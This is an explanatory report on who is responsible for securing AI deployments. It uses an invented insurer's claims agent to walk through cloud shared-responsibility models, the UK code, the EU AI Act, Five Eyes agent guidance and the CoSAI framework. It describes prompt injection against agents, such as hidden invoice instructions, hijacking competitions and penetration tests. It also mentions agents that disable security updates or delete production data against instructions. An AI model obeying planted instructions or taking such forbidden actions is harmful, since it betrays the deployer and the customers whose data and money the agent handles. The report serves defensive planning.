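# Who is responsible for securing an AI deployment, and how training, shared tools and collaboration support the division of work

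## Who builds, runs and uses an AI deployment, and why its security is shared

An AI deployment is an AI system at work in an organisation's operations, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a program that sorts hospital referrals. Securing it means keeping attackers from stealing its data, corrupting its output or misusing its powers. Most organisations buy a model from one company, rent computing power from another, often pay a third to build the product, and then connect the result to their own records. Each party controls a part of the system that the others cannot inspect or repair. When companies first moved their systems to the cloud, the industry addressed a similar problem with the shared responsibility model, a published table showing which security duties fall to the provider and which to the customer. AI suppliers have adopted the idea with mixed success.

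### An insurer's agent and the parties behind it

Suppose an insurer puts an AI agent on its customer-service desk. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. This one answers questions about policies, reads the emails and invoices that claimants send, looks up claims, corrects addresses and pays claims of up to £500. Such an arrangement is ordinary. Allianz (2026), the German insurance group, counts more than 900 AI uses in its internal register and announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026. FStech's *Allianz and Anthropic strike global deal to deploy responsible AI in insurance* reports that agents will handle intake documents and claims processing in motor and health insurance under the deal, and that people will stay involved in sensitive or complex cases.

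Five parties have a hand in the invented insurer's agent.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model and sells access through a programming interface | Its training data and test results, and the text sent to the model, as far as the contract allows | The model's behaviour, by training it further or releasing a new version |
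| Platform provider | The cloud company that hosts the application | Accounts, network traffic, machine logs | The separation between customers, the access controls it offers |
| Application developer | The contractor that built the agent | The agent's instructions, code and tool connections | All of these, and the filters around the model |
| Data custodian | The insurer's database team | The claims records and who opens them | The agent's permissions on those records |
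| Business owner | The insurer's head of claims | The claims process, complaints, losses | What the agent may do, and when a person must approve it |

The insurer as a whole is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Its customers see only a chat window, but anyone with an email address can change what the agent reads.

The gaps in the table matter as much as the entries. The developer does not know that this agent can pay claims, and the head of claims has probably never looked at the model's test results.

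### The basic attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference for naming attacks on AI. Most of the attacks that concern the insurer need only a definition and an example.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text the model reads, to make it act against its operator's wishes. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell an insurer's agent in chat to ignore its rules and show another claimant's file. In an indirect injection, the attacker never talks to the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only needs to place content where the agent will look, such as in a web page, email, document or database record. For example, a repair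 invoice might contain an instruction to approve payment, hidden in white text on a white background. Insurers are particularly vulnerable to this because accepting documents from strangers is a large part of their business.

Data poisoning happens earlier, in the material a model learns from or consults. If the contractor tunes the agent on old claims correspondence, forged letters among the real ones could teach it to favour one garage's invoices. Attackers can also tamper with a model file itself. For example, if the contractor downloads a small free model from a public library to sort incoming post, the file could contain malicious code.

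Stolen credentials were a problem before AI. A contractor who leaves the database password in the source code gives anyone who reads it the agent's access to the database. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on public model-sharing sites, advises developers to keep such secrets out of code and software images and to have a dedicated service supply them while the program runs.

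Excessive permissions increase the damage an attack can do. The security foundation OWASP, which publishes a regular list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, calls the problem excessive agency and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The insurer's agent might have a delete function that nobody needs, or a database account that can open every claim when the caller has only one. Its ability to pay without a person's approval falls under autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 list.

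Practitioners' votes put prompt injection first in that list for the third year running. Ranked by recorded incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that few clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is hard to check, and ordinary security flaws also do plenty of damage. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an attack in February 2026 on Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. An automated agent from the security company CodeWall found 22 interfaces that required no login, then used SQL injection, a database attack almost thirty years old, to gain full read and write access. Retraining the model would not have closed any of those interfaces. In the insurer's case, the contractor would have had to find such interfaces.

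### The cloud model and its first AI versions

A company that runs its own data centre secures everything in it. When it moves to the cloud, some of those duties pass to the provider, and the usual formula is that the provider secures the cloud while the customer secures what it puts in the cloud. How much passes depends on the operating model. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* distinguishes three:

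- With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and still looks after operating systems, network controls, applications and data.
- With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating systems, which leaves the customer its applications and data.
- With software as a service (SaaS), the provider hosts and manages a finished application. The customer still decides who may log in and what data goes in.

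The insurer's agent is a contractor's application on a managed platform with a hosted model, which makes it PaaS. A ready-made assistant on subscription would have been SaaS. If the insurer had rented machines and run a downloaded model on them, it would have been responsible for patching, for protecting the model file and for every filter around the model.

Manral (2023) made an early attempt to extend this scheme to generative AI in *Generative AI*, a July 2023 post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The post divides duties between an "AI service provider" and an "AI service user". Under IaaS, the user chooses the model, checks the origins of the model and its training data, hosts it and filters the prompts. Under PaaS, the provider secures the model and the data behind it, and the two sides split the filtering. The SaaS entry is harder to apply because it assigns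 application security and much of the prompt filtering to the "service user", which the post defines as whoever builds applications on the provider's services. An insurer that subscribes to a finished assistant cannot tell whether it or the assistant's vendor has these duties. The post mentions the enterprise as a third party but gives it no separate duties.

Microsoft instead divides the system into three layers. The AI platform layer contains the model, its weights, its training data, the machines, and a safety system that filters inputs and outputs. The application layer contains the product built on the model, including its plugins and data connections, and needs its own safety system. The usage layer covers people's access, the rules of acceptable use, and whether staff understand how an AI tool differs from other software. Security duties generally go to whoever performs the tasks in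 a layer, but in every operating model Microsoft expects customers to set usage policies, review processes and training, and to manage identities, devices and access.

Microsoft recommends starting with SaaS, moving to PaaS only where the finished products fall short, and building custom models only with deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft sells the finished products, so it benefits from this advice. The advice is also sensible for an insurer with a small security team, as long as the insurer remembers that buying a finished product reduces its workload but also lets it see less of the system.

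ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the customer to the driver. The comparison shows a duty that is easy to miss in a two-column table, which is that the platform must explain the model provider's conditions in words the customer can follow. If the provider's terms allow it to train on customers' data, for instance, the platform has to tell customers and let them opt out. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the insurer's agent, unlike a car, might follow instructions that a stranger has planted in the material it reads.

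### Where the cloud model stops fitting

Unlike a permission setting on a cloud storage folder, which consistently admits or refuses a stranger, an AI model may resist an attack on one attempt and fail on the next. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant to 8.5% on the least. The organisers let attackers see the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers rarely can, so they treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

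Even a 0.5% chance of success per attempt is a risk when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios take much longer to break than others and attackers learn from their failures, but successes in the competition did grow roughly in line with attempts. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, also notes that even moderate success rates add up as agents act more often. Newer models resist the competition's attacks far better. However, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to search for attacks and broke through every model they tested. They advise against relying on hardening the model alone.

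So the developer can report a rate under stated conditions, but it cannot give the guarantee a cloud provider gives about a locked folder. Someone at the insurer has to decide whether that rate is acceptable in a system that pays claims.

The way language models handle text keeps the rate from falling to zero. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. If a programmer marks a customer's entry as data, the database will never run it as a command. A language model has no built-in equivalent. It takes in one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and training or labels can only make it more likely to favour the operator's instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which an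 attacker tricks a privileged program into acting on the attacker's behalf. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the weakness.

This makes duties hard to divide. On a rented machine, the technical barrier between provider and customer also marks where their duties divide. A prompt has no such barrier, because the contractor's instructions, the policyholder's question and the stranger's invoice all reach the developer's model as one text. When instructions in the invoice override the others, the contractor has let the invoice in, the model has followed it, and the data custodian's permissions have allowed the model to carry out those instructions.

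The harm an injection can do is separate from how often it succeeds. According to David C, an injection can do as much harm as the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the insurer's agent can read only the claim under discussion, the white text on the invoice achieves little. If the same model can open the whole claims database and send email, the same text can cause a large data breach. The weakness in the developer's model is the same in both cases. The insurer's own staff made the difference when they set the agent's access, perhaps without knowing that the weakness existed.

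Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, argues that AI does not need a new scheme because the cloud industry has already solved the problem in concept, and its SaaS, PaaS and IaaS categories carry over. But when the company's researchers reported flaws in AI tools, almost all vendors answered "It's not our problem", saying they were responsible for the model and not for prompt injection or browser security. The piece gives only the researchers' side, but it describes a dispute over who is responsible for what, which the three cloud categories do not settle. The cloud practice of writing duties down is worth keeping, but two columns are too few for AI, and a duty in one column may depend on a fact known only to a party in another.

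### Answering for the result and doing the work

Tables of duties often blur the distinction between the responsible party, which does the work, and the accountable party, which answers for the result. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, applies this distinction to human override, the means by which a person stops an agent. It makes application developers responsible for building the override and the deploying organisation accountable for the policy and training that govern its use. In the insurer's case, the contractor is responsible for building the stop button, and the insurer is accountable if nobody on the night shift knows when to press it.

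A company that delegates work remains accountable to its customers for it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. CoSAI recounts that the airline had argued the chatbot was a separate entity.

One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, assigns the main responsibility for privacy and security to the deployer, which chooses the vendors and their terms, enforces the rules on data, and alone has a continuing relationship with the users. This respondent, who has experience on the deployer's side, still leaves secondary duties with the model and infrastructure companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, gives a reason why these companies must keep some duties. A developer can limit a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive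 training data more reliably than each of its customers could separately. According to the analysis, reducing risk more generally depends on measures that rely on one another and on timely access to knowledge along the whole supply chain.

Knowledge and control belong to different parties. Dividing duties can work only if each party knows its part, has the means to do it, and tells the others what they need to know.

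*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when developers rely on others for security. In 2025, IBM's research division attacked two commercial agent products with their owners' cooperation. One was an assistant that fixed software bugs whenever a user tagged a report. Its developers held that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could hide instructions in a report that the agent would process and the user would see only as blank space, so the user had no means of checking them. The same developers trusted the company's existing cloud monitoring, which watched for trouble from outside. It raised no alarm when the agent misbehaved, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The other product was a platform for building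 agents, whose developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use.

Two early products are a small sample. Eykholt and colleagues argue that typical developers and users can no longer keep up with the ways of attacking an agent, which qualifies the case for telling everyone more. They think researchers should instead supply ready-made protections, such as a sealed environment that a developer can switch on without being an expert in prompt injection. That would reduce what the insurer's contractor has to know. But someone would still have to set the limits inside the sealed environment, and neither the researchers nor the cloud company can say which claims the agent should be able to open.

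## Duties that standards and laws already assign

Before the insurer negotiates with its suppliers, it needs to know which duties are not negotiable. Laws bind it regardless of its contracts. A voluntary standard is not binding unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it, but the insurer can use it as a list of demands that a supplier will struggle to call unreasonable. Government guidance is not binding either, but after an incident an investigator may compare the insurer's earlier actions with it. All these texts assign duties by role but name the roles differently, so the insurer has to work out which roles it holds under each.

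### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) sets out 13 principles covering an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. In the consultation beforehand, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government meant the code to become an international standard, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025).

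The code defines five stakeholder groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators, the code's term for deployers, embed or deploy one in their infrastructure. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that it affects only indirectly.

An organisation can hold several of these roles at once. In the insurer's case, the model company is a developer, and so is the contractor, which adapts the model into an agent. The contractor may also be a system operator, because that group includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. The insurer is a system operator and, through its database team, a data custodian. If claims staff start rewriting the agent's instructions, the insurer is arguably also a developer.

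The cloud company is harder to place because none of the code's groups covers platform providers as such. The code mentions cloud operators only in provision 6.6, which recommends that developers and deployers make sure their cloud contracts support compliance. A cloud company that runs the agent for the insurer might count as a system operator, but one that only rents out a platform probably has no duties under the code.

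In both texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Because the code is voluntary, a "shall" in it is in effect a condition of claiming to follow it.

ETSI kept the provisions almost word for word and renumbered them, so that provision 3.2 became 5.1.3-2. It made larger changes to the definitions, and a company that only maintains a system after launch now counts as a system operator. ETSI also linked the groups to the EU AI Act, under which developers can be "providers" and system operators can be "deployers", or providers too if they change the system. It dropped the British table of typical cases, which helped organisations find their group. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it, but the standard remains voluntary. Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary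 Code".

### What the parties owe one another

Most of the code covers what each organisation does on its own, such as keeping an inventory, training staff or publishing a policy on vulnerability reports. Fewer provisions require one party to do something for another, and these are the most useful to a deployer.

| British number | ETSI number | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | Developers tell deployers about threats they cannot resolve, and deployers tell end-users | Shall |
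| 7.2 | 5.2.3-2 | Deployers can justify, with documents, their use of any poorly documented or poorly secured component | Shall |
| 8.1 | 5.2.4-1 | Developers document the system's design and maintenance plans | Shall |
| 8.1 | 5.2.4-1 | Developers give that documentation to deployers and data custodians | Should |
| 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers release hashes of the model components they supply | Shall |
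| 9.2 | 5.2.5-2 | Deployers test the system before use, with developers' support | Shall |
| 9.3 | 5.2.5-3 | Developers share their test findings with deployers | Should |
| 10.2 | 5.3.1-2 | External developers give deployers the information they need to guide end-users | Shall |
| 11.1 | 5.4.1-1 | Developers supply security updates where possible and notify deployers | Shall |
| 11.3 | 5.4.1-3 | Developers help deployers evaluate model changes, for example through preview access | Should |

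Prompt injection is the obvious case for provision 3.2. No model company can remove the weakness, so the insurer must be told about it and plan around it. But the model company's customer is the contractor, and the provision does not specify whether the model company or the contractor must warn the insurer. The insurer must then warn end-users, including its policyholders. Telling them that hidden text in a document can mislead the agent also informs anyone planning a fraud, and the provision makes no exception for that. A general warning would probably be enough, because describing the risks and impacts in detail is only recommended.

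The code protects a buyer least on documentation and test findings. The insurer *shall* test the agent before use, but the contractor only *should* share its own results. A contractor that withholds them still complies, and the insurer has to repeat the work or test without knowing what the contractor found. However, provision 10.2 requires an external developer to supply everything the deployer needs to write guidance for end-users, and that guidance must cover the system's limitations and potential failure modes. An insurer that asks for the failure modes under 8.1 and doesn't get them can therefore ask again under 10.2.

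If the documents never arrive, provision 7.2 requires the insurer, as the deployer, to justify in writing why it is using the component anyway, assess the risk, and put controls in place to reduce it. It must also share the justification with end-users. The code's example of a good reason is that no other supplier existed. This encourages buyers to prefer well-documented products, which is sensible where such products exist. If there are none, the supplier's omission mainly creates paperwork for the customer.

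The provision on hashes is firmer but narrower. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the string. If the contractor downloads a small model to sort incoming post, it can compare the file's hash with the one the developer published to confirm that nobody altered the file on the way. This check cannot reveal data poisoning that took place before the developer published the hash. It also cannot be used on the main model, because the insurer accesses that model over the internet and never holds it as a file.

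Provision 2.6 may be the most important for an agent that pays claims. Developers and deployers *shall* both ensure that an AI system has only the permissions its function requires, and that someone has assessed the risk of each. Neither text makes this a duty of one party to the other, so the contractor and the insurer share it equally. The data custodian *shall* ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. Developers *should*, but need not, verify that the custodian's controls made it into the finished system.

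The UK government's table of typical cases also shows a gap: organisations that offer or sell models and components, but neither develop nor deploy them, "are not likely to be in scope". The government expects its codes on software security and on cyber governance to cover them instead. ETSI removed the table but did not extend its definitions to these organisations, so the gap probably remains. The public library from which the contractor takes its post-sorting model could be one of them. If the library offers a file containing malicious code, the contractor and the insurer are responsible for checking it, because they must assess any outside component they use. The library is better placed to do this, since it could scan every file once for all its users.

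### The EU AI Act along the value chain

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding and can apply outside the Union. Its scope article, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems on the Union market, wherever they are established. It also covers foreign deployers when people in the Union use the system's output, so a British insurer with policyholders in Dublin should assume that it is affected.

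The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this definition alongside the text of *Article 25*. Because the definition includes having a system developed, the insurer may be the provider of its agent as well as the deployer. It commissioned the agent and runs it under its own brand, even though the contractor wrote all the code.

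How much that matters depends on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which for insurance are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The insurer's agent answers questions and pays small motor or home claims, so it is probably outside the high-risk rules. If so, the Act places no specific cybersecurity duty on the insurer. That would change if the health division began giving the agent applicants' medical answers and asking it to suggest premiums.

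Article 15 is the main cybersecurity rule. It requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. "Appropriate" does not specify an acceptable rate of successful hijacking, which technical standards are meant to help determine.

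**Article 25** decides when the role of provider moves. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current wording from the official consolidated text. A deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
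- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Only the first of these mentions contracts, and it allows the parties to allocate the duties differently between themselves. The health division's experiment with premiums would fall under the third. If the insurer had bought a ready-made assistant, one department's decision about what to ask it could turn the insurer from a customer into a provider, which would have to complete a conformity assessment and keep technical documentation.

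The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The British code recommends much the same things but does not require them. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can do that in a single clause of its terms, so the insurer needs to read those terms before the health division starts its experiment.

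Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and check that any input data the deployer controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Financial institutions can satisfy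 the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so an insurer under those rules might not need a second monitoring regime.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The provider's duty to keep logs has the same limit, according to Eduverse's text of Article 16. On a managed platform, a cloud company that is neither provider nor deployer may hold the logs. Unless the insurer arranges access in advance, the cloud company could follow its own schedule and delete the record of an attack without any party breaching the Act.

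**Article 55** applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The insurer's model probably comes from such a company, and if its weights were stolen, attackers could practice attacks on a private copy. Article 55 gives the insurer no right to see the test results. Article 53 is more useful to it because it requires providers of general-purpose models to give those who build systems on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations.

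### What the 2026 amendments moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties above. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Articles 15, 25 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

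The reason was a lack of standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Companies that follow a "harmonised" standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management. EN 304 223 is not harmonised, so an insurer that follows it fully gets good security practice but no legal presumption of compliance.

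Systems in service before the new dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, which is poor practice for software that needs regular repair. The European Union made a partial exception for systems that public authorities will use. Providers and deployers of these systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

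The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 15, 26 and 55, but they weakened the separate duty on staff's AI literacy. They strengthened the supply-chain rules, so companies that breach the cooperation or written-agreement duties in Article 25 will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also repeated in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

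The duties on general-purpose models kept their original schedule. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. As of December 2026, the Act's cybersecurity duties therefore bind the largest model companies but not yet the providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

Neither the code nor the Act deals with agents in any detail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, does. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026) dates it to 1 May 2026 and describes it as the first joint guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, as this intelligence alliance is known. It groups the risks into five categories:

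- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the agent up, for example by checking its permissions only once, when it starts.
- Behaviour risks include agents that find harmful shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a system's running time might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
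- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data, through which one failure can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the insurer's case. An organisation's agent sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling tool from another company without reviewing the tool's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on its old authorisations, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies trace the damage to static permissions and weak separation between the agents. Checking permissions at every request and separating the agents more strictly would have limited the damage, and neither measure depends on how well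 the model resists manipulation.

The section on accountability is mostly about tracing errors to their cause. Agents may start secondary tasks or create other agents out of the operator's sight, and may respond differently to the same prompt. Their logs are long and repetitive, and some tools act outside the monitored area. In the agencies' example, several agents together wrongly approve a payment, and investigators cannot tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Better logs would help investigators find the cause, but not determine which company is responsible for the payment. The Australian Signals Directorate leaves that to the organisation, which it says should define legal accountability and risk ownership in its policies.

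The guidance addresses its design advice mainly to developers, and its advice on deploying and operating agents to vendors and operators together. Vendors and operators should introduce agents in phases, widening access as experience grows, and configure them to stop and ask a person when unsure. They should monitor the agents' internal processes as well as their outputs, and prevent agents from altering their own logs. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Privileged actions need short-lived credentials. The agencies do not divide these duties between vendor and operator, so each can reasonably assume that the other is handling a given duty.

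The most contested sentence is in the introduction: organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, it rules out the insurer's agent, which reads personal data and spends money. It also conflicts with much current practice. The introduction also reports that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Allianz has announced agents for claims processing, and Crowell & Moring cite a forecast by the research company Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years.

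However, widespread use is weak evidence that the advice is wrong. Crowell & Moring also report that only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for their agents. They describe a company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite explicit instructions not to run destructive commands. A forecast, an opinion survey and an anecdote cannot show how often agents fail, but they give no reason to think that adopters have overcome the risks the agencies describe.

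The guidance is not consistent on this point. Its conclusion advises organisations to *begin* with low-risk tasks, and its recommendations include several layers of approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The more workable reading is that an organisation should start with low-risk tasks and justify each step beyond them. For the insurer, that means judging each of the agent's tasks separately. Answering questions about policy terms is low-risk. Correcting an address is riskier than it looks, because it could redirect a payment or a letter full of personal details. Even with a £500 limit on each claim, 200 false claims for the full amount would cost £100,000. The agent could begin by preparing payments for a person to approve, and the insurer could add a daily cap before letting it pay claims without approval.

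### The insurer's duties by legal force

Claims files are personal data, so data protection law also applies, whatever the AI Act's timetable. ETSI and the UK government both note that data protection duties exist alongside their own provisions. Under British and EU data protection law, the insurer is the "controller" because it decides how to use the files, and it must keep them secure. Companies that handle the data for the insurer are "processors" and have their own security duties. For a cloud company, which the AI texts barely mention, these may be the firmest obligations. None of the texts mentions the head of claims, who decides what the agent may do.

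The table assumes the agent stays off the high-risk list. The third column shows what would follow if the insurer began using the agent to price health cover.

| Party | Binding now | Binding from 2 December 2027 if high-risk | Voluntary "shall" (code and ETSI) | Recommendation or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Article 55, if its model carries systemic risk; Article 53 documentation | Written agreement with the system's provider | Warn of threats it cannot resolve; test before release; release hashes of components it supplies | Share documentation and test findings |
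| Cloud company | Data protection security duties as a processor | Written agreement, if it supplies tools or services for the system | None by name; a deployer's duties if it runs the agent under contract | Vendors' share of the Five Eyes practices, if it sells agents |
| Contractor | Data protection security duties, if it handles claims data | Written agreement with the insurer; a provider's duties if it markets the system under its own name | Limit permissions; assess outside components; test before release | Share test findings; verify the data custodian's controls |
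| Insurer | Data protection security duties as controller | Article 26 as deployer; Article 15 as well, if it is the provider | Test before use; limit permissions; keep logs; justify poorly documented components | Start with low-risk tasks; require approval for high-impact actions |
| Insurer's database team | Carries out the insurer's data protection duties | Helps the insurer check the input data it controls | Confirm that the use suits the data's sensitivity; keep an inventory | Specify controls that the contractor can verify |
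| Public model library | No AI security duty specific to this deployment | No written agreement for free, open-source components other than general-purpose models | Probably none | Separate British codes on software and governance |

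## Dividing the remaining duties among suppliers and the deployer

Laws and standards don't clearly assign much of the security work on the insurer's agent. None of them specifies who must filter incoming invoices or patch the software that runs the agent. The British code requires limits on the agent's permissions, but it gives that duty to both the contractor and the insurer. The parties have to divide these duties among themselves, preferably before an incident.

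CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) contains a method for this, which comes down to four steps:

1. List the components of the system.
2. Identify the operating model of each component.
3. List the security activities that each component needs.
4. Name exactly one accountable party for each activity, and then whoever does the work.

CoSAI wants one party named as responsible because, after an incident, the model company tends to blame the configuration, the cloud company its customer, and the application team the limits of the model. CoSAI lists faster responses from vendors among the benefits of its method but reports no measurements, so the case for the method rests on reasoning.

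### Five layers and eight personas

Microsoft's scheme has three layers, for the platform, the application and its use. CoSAI has five:

- Business and usage covers the deployer's policies, the rules of its industry and the people who use the system. The insurer's £500 payment limit belongs here.
- Information covers the data and the rules on who may see it, such as the claims records.
- Application covers the product built around the model, with its instructions, tools and filters.
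- Platform covers the machines and services that run the model and the agent.
- Model provider covers the model itself, its training data and its testing.

Requirements pass down the layers. Suppose the insurer decides that claimants may see only their own claims. The database team must then classify the records accordingly, the contractor must build a check into the look-up tool, and the cloud company must supply a reliable way to tell users apart.

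CoSAI also defines eight personas, which are the kinds of organisation or person that can be responsible for something in a layer. One organisation can hold several personas. The table applies them to the insurer, assuming that the contractor uses the cloud company's agent service, which plans the agent's steps, calls its tools and keeps track of each conversation.

| Persona | Main duties | In the insurer's case |
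|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train, test and document the model | The model company; for the small post-sorting model, whoever published it |
| Model serving | Run the model securely and check what goes in and out | The model company; for the post-sorting model, the contractor |
| Platform provider | Secure the infrastructure and supply access controls and encryption | The cloud company |
| Agentic platform provider | Run agents and contain their use of tools | The cloud company |
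| Application developer | Build filters, input checks and user access into the product | The contractor |
| Data provider | Check the quality and origin of data, and classify it | The insurer's database team |
| System governance | Set policies and acceptable risk, and enforce compliance | The insurer's risk staff and head of claims |
| System users | Follow the rules and report problems | Claims staff and policyholders |

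A garage that emails an invoice is an exception among the suppliers. It provides data that the agent reads, but the sender may be a fraudster, and nobody can hold a fraudster to a duty of data quality. Someone on the insurer's side therefore has to be responsible for allowing the agent to read documents from outsiders.

### One system with two operating models

As a whole, the insurer's agent counts as PaaS. The second step of the method requires more detail, and CoSAI warns that few business systems fit a single operating model. The contractor downloaded the small model that sorts incoming post and runs it itself, so that component is much closer to IaaS. The contractor must therefore test and protect the small model, while the model company does this for the main one. If the insurer labelled the whole system PaaS, it could easily assume that a provider was looking after the small model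 too.

CoSAI adds a fourth operating model, Agent-PaaS, to the usual three for platforms that run agents. The customer defines the agent's workflows, selects its tools and sets the rules for human override. The provider supplies the machinery that coordinates the agent, the connectors to other systems and the override controls.

The word "customer" can cover more than one party in all four. To the cloud company, the contractor and the insurer are both on the customer's side. A table with one column for the provider and one for the customer therefore separates the cloud company's duties from everyone else's, but not the contractor's from the insurer's. CoSAI has more detailed tables for that purpose, which list components such as "integration security" and give a role to each of five parties.

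### Twelve activities and who answers for them

The table below applies the last two steps to the insurer. "Accountable now" describes the present arrangement. In the first alternative, the insurer subscribes to a finished claims assistant from a vendor. In the second, it rents machines, runs an open model and the agent's software on them, and keeps the contractor as developer.

| Activity | Accountable now | Who does the work now | With a finished application | With a self-hosted open model |
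|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify claims data and decide what the agent may use | Insurer | Database team | Insurer | Insurer |
| Set the agent's database permissions | Insurer | Database team | Insurer | Insurer |
| Set payment limits and approval rules | Insurer | Head of claims | Insurer | Insurer |
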